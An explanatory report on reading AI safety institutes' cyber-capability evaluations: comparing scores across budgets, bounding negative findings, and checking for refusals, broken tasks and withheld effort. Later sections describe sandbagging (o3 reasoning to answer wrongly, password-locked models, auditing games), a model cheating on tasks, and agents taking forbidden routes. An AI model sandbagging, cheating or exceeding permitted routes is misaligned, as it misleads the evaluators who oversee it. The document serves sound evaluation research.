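A reader comparing two institutes' results should first check that the tasks and scoring rules match, because different tasks can reverse a ranking even within one institute. When CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, ahead of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at 42.2%, but on Cybench gpt-oss led by 49.5% to 40%. An institute that ran only one of these security benchmarks would have reported one model clearly ahead.

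Scores from two reports aren't always comparable, even on the same benchmark. In its assessment of 8 July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on a browser component. Two weeks later, a joint report by UK AISI and CAISI put the score at 24% without explaining the change. Kimi K3, the newer model in that report, scored 32%. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is 8 points if both scores come from the joint report, but almost 11 if GLM-5.2's score comes from CAISI's earlier assessment.

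If the tasks match, the next step is to compare the models at the same budget. This may require converting units, as with CAISI's weighted tokens. If one institute has published a capability curve, the reader can use it to find the score at the other institute's budget.

Runs that use the same number of tokens can differ widely in cost. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4, so $85 would cover about 71 V4 runs. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28. CAISI found much smaller differences when it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, with V4 ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Whether V4 is cheap therefore also depends on the model it is compared with.

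Even when tasks and budgets match, comparing two models' scores from one institute is usually more reliable than comparing scores from two institutes. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Comparing its 74% for V4 with another evaluator's score for Opus 4.6 would therefore probably make V4 look too weak. CAISI's own scores of 74% for V4 and 79% for Opus 4.6 come from the same set-up, so anything that lowers both equally doesn't affect the difference between them.

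A handicap that affects both models equally can still change the gap in percentage points. Suppose one institute gets 80% for model A and 67% for model B, while another, with a weaker scaffold, gets 20% and 11%. The lead is 13 points at the first institute and 9 at the second. In odds, the leads are the same:

- first institute: 80/20 = 4 for A and 67/33 ≈ 2 for B
- second institute: 20/80 = 0.25 for A and 11/89 ≈ 0.125 for B

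A's odds of success are twice B's at both institutes. CAISI's ability scale uses odds in the same way. The conversion is only approximate for a suite that mixes easy and hard tasks, but it's better than comparing percentage points when one set of scores is near zero or 100%.

Comparing models within one institute doesn't help if the set-up suits one model better than the other. Mathematics scores in CAISI's July assessment were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from GLM-5.2's developer. The five models listed were less than 4 points apart on each of the three mathematics tests, so a prompt that helped only some of them could have changed their order.

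The last check is whether the ranking holds under a different protocol, as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 does. K3 scored higher on ExploitBench and got further on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average against GLM-5.2's step 11. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 also did better on a different set of attacks, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved.

GLM-5.2's lead over V4 on security also holds, since GLM-5.2 did better on CTF-Archive-Diamond and in both of UK AISI's tests. The order of V4 and Sonnet 4.5 is less certain and probably depends on the test, since V4 matched the stronger Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

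### When capability curves cross

Two honest testers can rank the same models in opposite orders simply because they chose different token budgets. In an invented example, two models take the same test with the same scaffold. Their scores at a budget of t million tokens are

A(t) = 40 + 2 × log₂(t) and B(t) = 25 + 6 × log₂(t).

Model A is better with few tokens, but gains only 2 points each time the budget doubles. Model B starts lower and gains 6.

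| Token budget | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 43% | 33% | A by 10 |
| 5 million | 45% | 39% | A by 6 |
| 10 million | 47% | 45% | A by 2 |
| 25 million | 49% | 53% | B by 4 |
| 50 million | 51% | 59% | B by 8 |

The curves cross where 40 + 2 × log₂(t) = 25 + 6 × log₂(t). This gives log₂(t) = 3.75, or a budget of about 13.5 million tokens. An institute that stops at 2.5 million tokens will report a clear lead for A, and one that stops at 50 million will report a clear lead for B. Running more attempts at the same budgets would make each institute more certain of its own ranking, but the two rankings would still disagree.

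The crossing would also change an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If A were a closed model and B an open-weight model released six months later, the institute with the small budget would conclude that B was more than six months behind, while the institute with the large budget would conclude that it was less than six months behind. Publishing both curves would resolve the disagreement, because readers could see that A leads below about 13.5 million tokens and B leads above it. For a government worried about attackers who can pay for long runs, B is the more dangerous model.

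UK AISI's results on The Last Ones give a mild example of how the stopping point can affect a ranking. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model in the comparison. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled while Opus continued. A tester who had stopped the runs around step 7 could have ranked GLM-5.2 first.

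## Judging a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability

If one institute reports that a model completed an attack and another reports that it never did, both can be right, but the success matters more. One genuine success proves that the model has the ability under at least one protocol p (S(m, p) > 0 in the notation from the first section). Failures show only that a particular protocol didn't elicit the ability, and an attacker can try others. Ruling out the ability would require a score of zero under every protocol an attacker might use.

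Repeated failures can come from bad luck, refusals, a broken server or a model that isn't trying, and all of these produce the same score of zero. Testers have to check successes too, because an agent may have looked up a flag instead of solving the task, but reading the record of one successful attempt is usually enough to tell.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Bad luck is the easiest of these causes to measure. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability r in each independent attempt at a task. It then fails n times in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

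(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a true rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time, an evaluator who makes 60 attempts has about a one in six chance of seeing no successes. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

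The same n failures also put a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester did, that bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. To bring it down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, that is more than 5,800 failures, which would cost about $58,000 for a single task at $10 per attempt.

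Repetition alone therefore gives weak support for a negative finding about a long task. Partial credit can give better evidence. An agent that stalls at step 4 of 32 in all ten attempts is probably much further from a complete attack than one that reaches step 30, although the upper bound on the success rate is 26% for both.

The tester also has to use the right n. Ten failed attempts at each of six tasks make 60 attempts, but the 4.9% bound applies only to the average success rate over the six tasks. The agent could still have a 26% chance of success on one task and no chance on the other five. And if a missing program makes all 60 attempts fail, the attempts aren't independent, and the tester has learned little more from them than from a single attempt.

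The formula accounts only for chance. It takes the scaffold, prompts and budget as given, so a weak protocol produces the same bound as a strong one.

### The results on Zero Energy

In December 2026, UK AISI reported how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the simulated company network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth). GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, failed every time. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

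The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. Twelve successes in 12 attempts put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 22%.

That 22% would apply only to Sol under this protocol. According to Thesis9, UK AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Shorter time limits would have changed the Astra models' results. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest solution took 5 hours 18 minutes, so a tester who stopped every attempt after five hours would have recorded 12 failures. The upper bound would again have been 22%, even though the model succeeded every time when it could run for longer. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes into failures.

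A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI intended, though no login credentials. They began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so the successes don't show that either Astra model could have broken in from outside. The error makes Sol's failure slightly stronger evidence that it lacks the capability, because Sol failed even with the extra access. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

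### Other causes of false negatives

Each cause of a false negative calls for a different check:

| Cause | Possible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | No successes in only a few attempts | Make more attempts and calculate the upper bound |
| Low budget | Attempts reach the limit while still making progress | Raise the budget, since long tasks can produce late successes |
| Weak scaffold or prompt | The same mistake in many attempts | Try another scaffold, and tune on separate tasks |
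| Refusals | Apologies, or long stretches without useful tool calls | Count them and rerun with a version that doesn't refuse |
| Limited access | Active filters, hidden reasoning or no fine-tuning | Ask the developer for more access and publish what it provided |
| Faulty environment | Every model fails, or stronger models do worse | Have a person solve the task on the same system |
| Withheld effort | Perhaps none | Fine-tune the model on correct examples |

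### Refusals and limited access

The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how refusals can spoil a result. The study covered nine anonymised models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times each. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts by hand, then used programs to search for patterns in the 6,390 transcripts, which record everything each agent wrote and did.

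About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variations on an apology and a refusal. B4 usually sent them through the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't comment on B4's ability to solve tasks the model hadn't attempted.

The upper bound should therefore be calculated only from attempts in which the agent tried. If the agent refuses in three of ten attempts and fails in the other seven, the bound rises from 26% to 35%. If it refuses in all ten, the test provides no bound. Even the 35% bound relies on the assumption that the agent would have done about as well in the refused attempts as in the others.

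Some models in the study started work but later gave up, declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. On ten unsolved tasks, such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of the messages from three of the models. The AI Security Institute's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. Better prompts might have kept these agents working, but the study didn't test that.

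Automatic counts can miss refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* scores refused attempts as failures but sensibly publishes the refusal rate separately, so readers can see how much refusals might have lowered the result. But its text detector looks for apologies and policy phrases only in messages without a tool call, so it would probably have missed most of B4's refusals, which were sent as tool calls.

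Testers usually need the developer's help to remove refusals rather than just count them. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. METR published this list and disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post. Both disclosures help readers judge a result, since an outsider with only the public version couldn't have run the same test.

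*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three standard levels of access for testers, ranging from only using the model, with minimal information about it, to examining its internals with comprehensive information. The paper argues that more access can reduce false negatives, though it somewhat weakens security and takes staff time, and that too little time also weakens a test. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so testers who report only that their access was appropriate tell readers very little about what access they had.

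### Reading failed attempts

A task that no model solves may be very hard or broken. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a search for broken tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents failed relatively often. They then used language models to assess whether the graders should have accepted the agents' answers, and checked the flagged tasks by hand.

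Half of the 50 tasks had errors. Nine had answers marked correct that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 agents, the average share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 tasks without errors.

The search began with tasks that agents had failed, so some rise was likely, and the estimate depends on the manual checks. The rule that all five attempts must succeed is also unusually sensitive to faults. The same search would still work in security tests, but a human expert should also attempt any tasks that remain unsolved, using the same machines and tools. If the expert succeeds, the environment at least allows a solution.

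A fault in a test can also change how an agent behaves. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that misconfigurations in UK AISI's tests led agents to conclude, wrongly, that a task had no permitted solution, so they looked for forbidden routes. A more cautious agent might have stopped, and its score would have suggested that it lacked the skill.

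Cheating creates a similar problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, and that the model's result depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated. Counting them as successes credits the model with skill it didn't show. But these attempts aren't evidence that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly either, so they shouldn't be counted as failures that add to n in an upper bound.

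*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), by Dubois of UK AISI and colleagues, sets out a method for this kind of review. It separates signs of trouble in the environment, such as ambiguous instructions, from signs of trouble in the agent, such as repeatedly calling a tool that has failed. A tester who finds ambiguous instructions needs to fix the task and run it again, while an agent stuck in a loop may need a better scaffold or may have reached the limit of its ability.

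The timing of a review also matters. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major bug in one scaffold only after the evaluation was finished, and had to remove the results. Reviewing pilot attempts first might have saved the expense.

No one can read thousands of transcripts in full, so institutes increasingly use language models to scan them, and these scanners make mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends comparing the scanners' labels with human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the scanner's instructions. In UK AISI's study, a scan of ten unsolved tasks found almost no problems with model B5, but a keyword search then found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's transcripts.

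### Models that withhold effort

Transcripts may not reveal sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Sometimes the model writes down its plan. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would count against it. Sandbagging is harder to detect when the model doesn't write down such a plan.

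*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) tested ways to recover hidden abilities, using models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers know exactly how much ability a method should recover from these models, which they don't know for ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored full performance, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow field. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, often worked too, but less reliably.

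In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the ability harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking, a kind of training that diverts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, for example by showing the model worked examples or writing the start of its answer. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning and anti-refusal training (which teaches a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) worked on the circuit-broken models. *The Elicitation Game* recommends that testers fine-tune whenever they can. Hacking tasks are more like programming than multiple-choice questions, so testers can't rely on good prompts alone to reveal a hidden hacking ability.

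The 2025 experiments also found that activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, didn't recover the hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, partly overturned that result. They start with pairs of examples in which the model answers honestly and underperforms, and find the direction v in which its internal state h differs between the two. They then set the model's position along that direction to its honest value, t*:

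h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way from locked to honest, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covered only 29% of the distance and recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. So a push in the right direction can fail just because it is too small.

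Setting the position to its honest value recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on 11 password-locked models, as much as fine-tuning did. It also worked on two of the models released with *The Elicitation Game* and partly on a third, but it failed on circuit-broken models. The method requires access to the model's internals and examples of honest performance. In most of these experiments, those examples came from a password or a similar switch. An institute testing an unfamiliar model has no password and may not know which of the model's answers are honest.

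*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise. One team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by underperforming on some tests, and another team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internals, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. The sandbagging models were hard to spot because they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes.

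With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the testers still classified only two of the five correctly. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was a poor way to identify the ones that were. That matters less for a negative finding, because a government that wants to know what a model can do needs the score after training, regardless of why the earlier score was low.

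Training helped only when it used the tasks on which the models were sandbagging. Demonstrations from other tests didn't help, in contrast to the 2024 results, and neither did anti-refusal training. On a cyber range, a correct demonstration might be the record of an entire attack that takes an expert 20 hours. If no such record exists, evaluators could try reinforcement learning on shorter security tasks, but these experiments give little reason to rely on it.

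Researchers deliberately gave all these models their hidden abilities. A model that learned to hide abilities on its own might be easier to catch, because it might reason openly about its plan, or harder, because it might resist training. Taylor and colleagues also built their models from a single base model and used tests with clear right answers. Their result is a good reason to fine-tune a model before reporting that it lacks a capability, but it doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will reveal everything.

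### Whether maximum elicitation overstates the danger

Some critics have the opposite worry, that a test with expert prompts, a large budget and no safeguards may show what a model can do in a laboratory rather than what criminals can do with it. For example, Thesis9 points out that the Zero Energy result doesn't show that anyone could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. OpenAI released that version with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive one for approved security users. The range had automated defences but no security team, and it was smaller than most company networks. The AI Security Institute describes its earlier ranges as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access.

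These are good reasons not to treat success on a range as a forecast of real attacks, but weaker reasons to elicit less. A test with safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole it, and a separate test with safeguards on can measure the public product. The budget doesn't seem extravagant either, since many amateurs could afford $168.

The better reply is to specify the attacker and match the protocol to that attacker's resources. The invented figures below assume that each attempt costs $168 and has a 0.1% chance of success.

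| | Amateur | Criminal group | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | On, with publicly known ways around them | Off | Off |
| Scaffold | Public, with plain prompts | Public, with tuned prompts | Custom-built |
| Fine-tuning | None | Only if the weights are public | Yes |
| Money | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Attempts | 5 | 595 | about 60,000 |
| Chance of at least one success | 0.5% | 45% | almost 100% |

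Calling this model harmless on the task would be roughly right for the amateur but badly wrong for the state. A monitored network may limit retries, which would reduce the advantage of having more money. But a better scaffold or fine-tuning would raise the 0.1% success rate itself for the stronger attackers.

What counts as a fault in the test also depends on the attacker. If a public model refuses an amateur's request, the refusal is part of the result, but it doesn't show what a state able to remove the safeguards could do with the model. UK AISI's transcript study similarly suggests defining a problem as anything that affects the claim a tester can make, given the threat the test is meant to represent.

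An institute with limited time should start with the strongest protocol it can run. If the model fails, the result also applies to most weaker attackers. If it succeeds, the institute can lower the budget, simplify the scaffold or switch on the safeguards to find out who else could do the same. Starting with the amateur's protocol takes fewer resources, but a failure then reveals little about what more capable attackers could do. That result may not even apply to amateurs for long, because skilled attackers can publish their scaffolds and prompts.

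### What a negative finding should disclose

A published finding needs enough detail for a reader to check what it rules out. An entry for The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, might contain the following invented information:

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal group with $20,000 |
| Model and access | Release version, safeguards off, reasoning visible, no fine-tuning |
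| Protocol | Best of three scaffolds tuned on another range; 100 million tokens and 72 hours per attempt |
| Result | No complete attack in 60 attempts; the furthest reached step 11 |
| Attempts without a fair trial | 4 refusals and 3 server faults |
| Upper bound | 5.5%, from the remaining 53 attempts |
| Check of the task | An expert completed the attack on the same servers |
| Transcript review | A program searched all 60 transcripts, and people read 15 |
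| Withheld effort | Not ruled out, because the developer didn't allow fine-tuning |
| Retest | After any new model version, or within six months |

These details show that the number of attempts does little to support the finding. The group could afford 235 attempts at $85 each, UK AISI's estimate for a run of this length with Claude Opus 4.5, and 53 failures can't rule out a success in 235. It is stronger evidence that no attempt got past step 11, but this would be weaker if the agent had reached step 11 just before its tokens ran out. The report should therefore include the capability curve for completed steps.

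The conclusion should claim no more than the test supports. If every attempt failed, the report can accurately say that no attempt succeeded under this protocol. Saying that the model cannot carry out the attack is a prediction about every other protocol, so a report that says this should explain why better elicitation is unlikely to change the result.

The finding should also name the exact model version, because even a small update can make the finding obsolete. No model had completed Cooling Tower, another of UK AISI's cyber ranges, until the institute tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.
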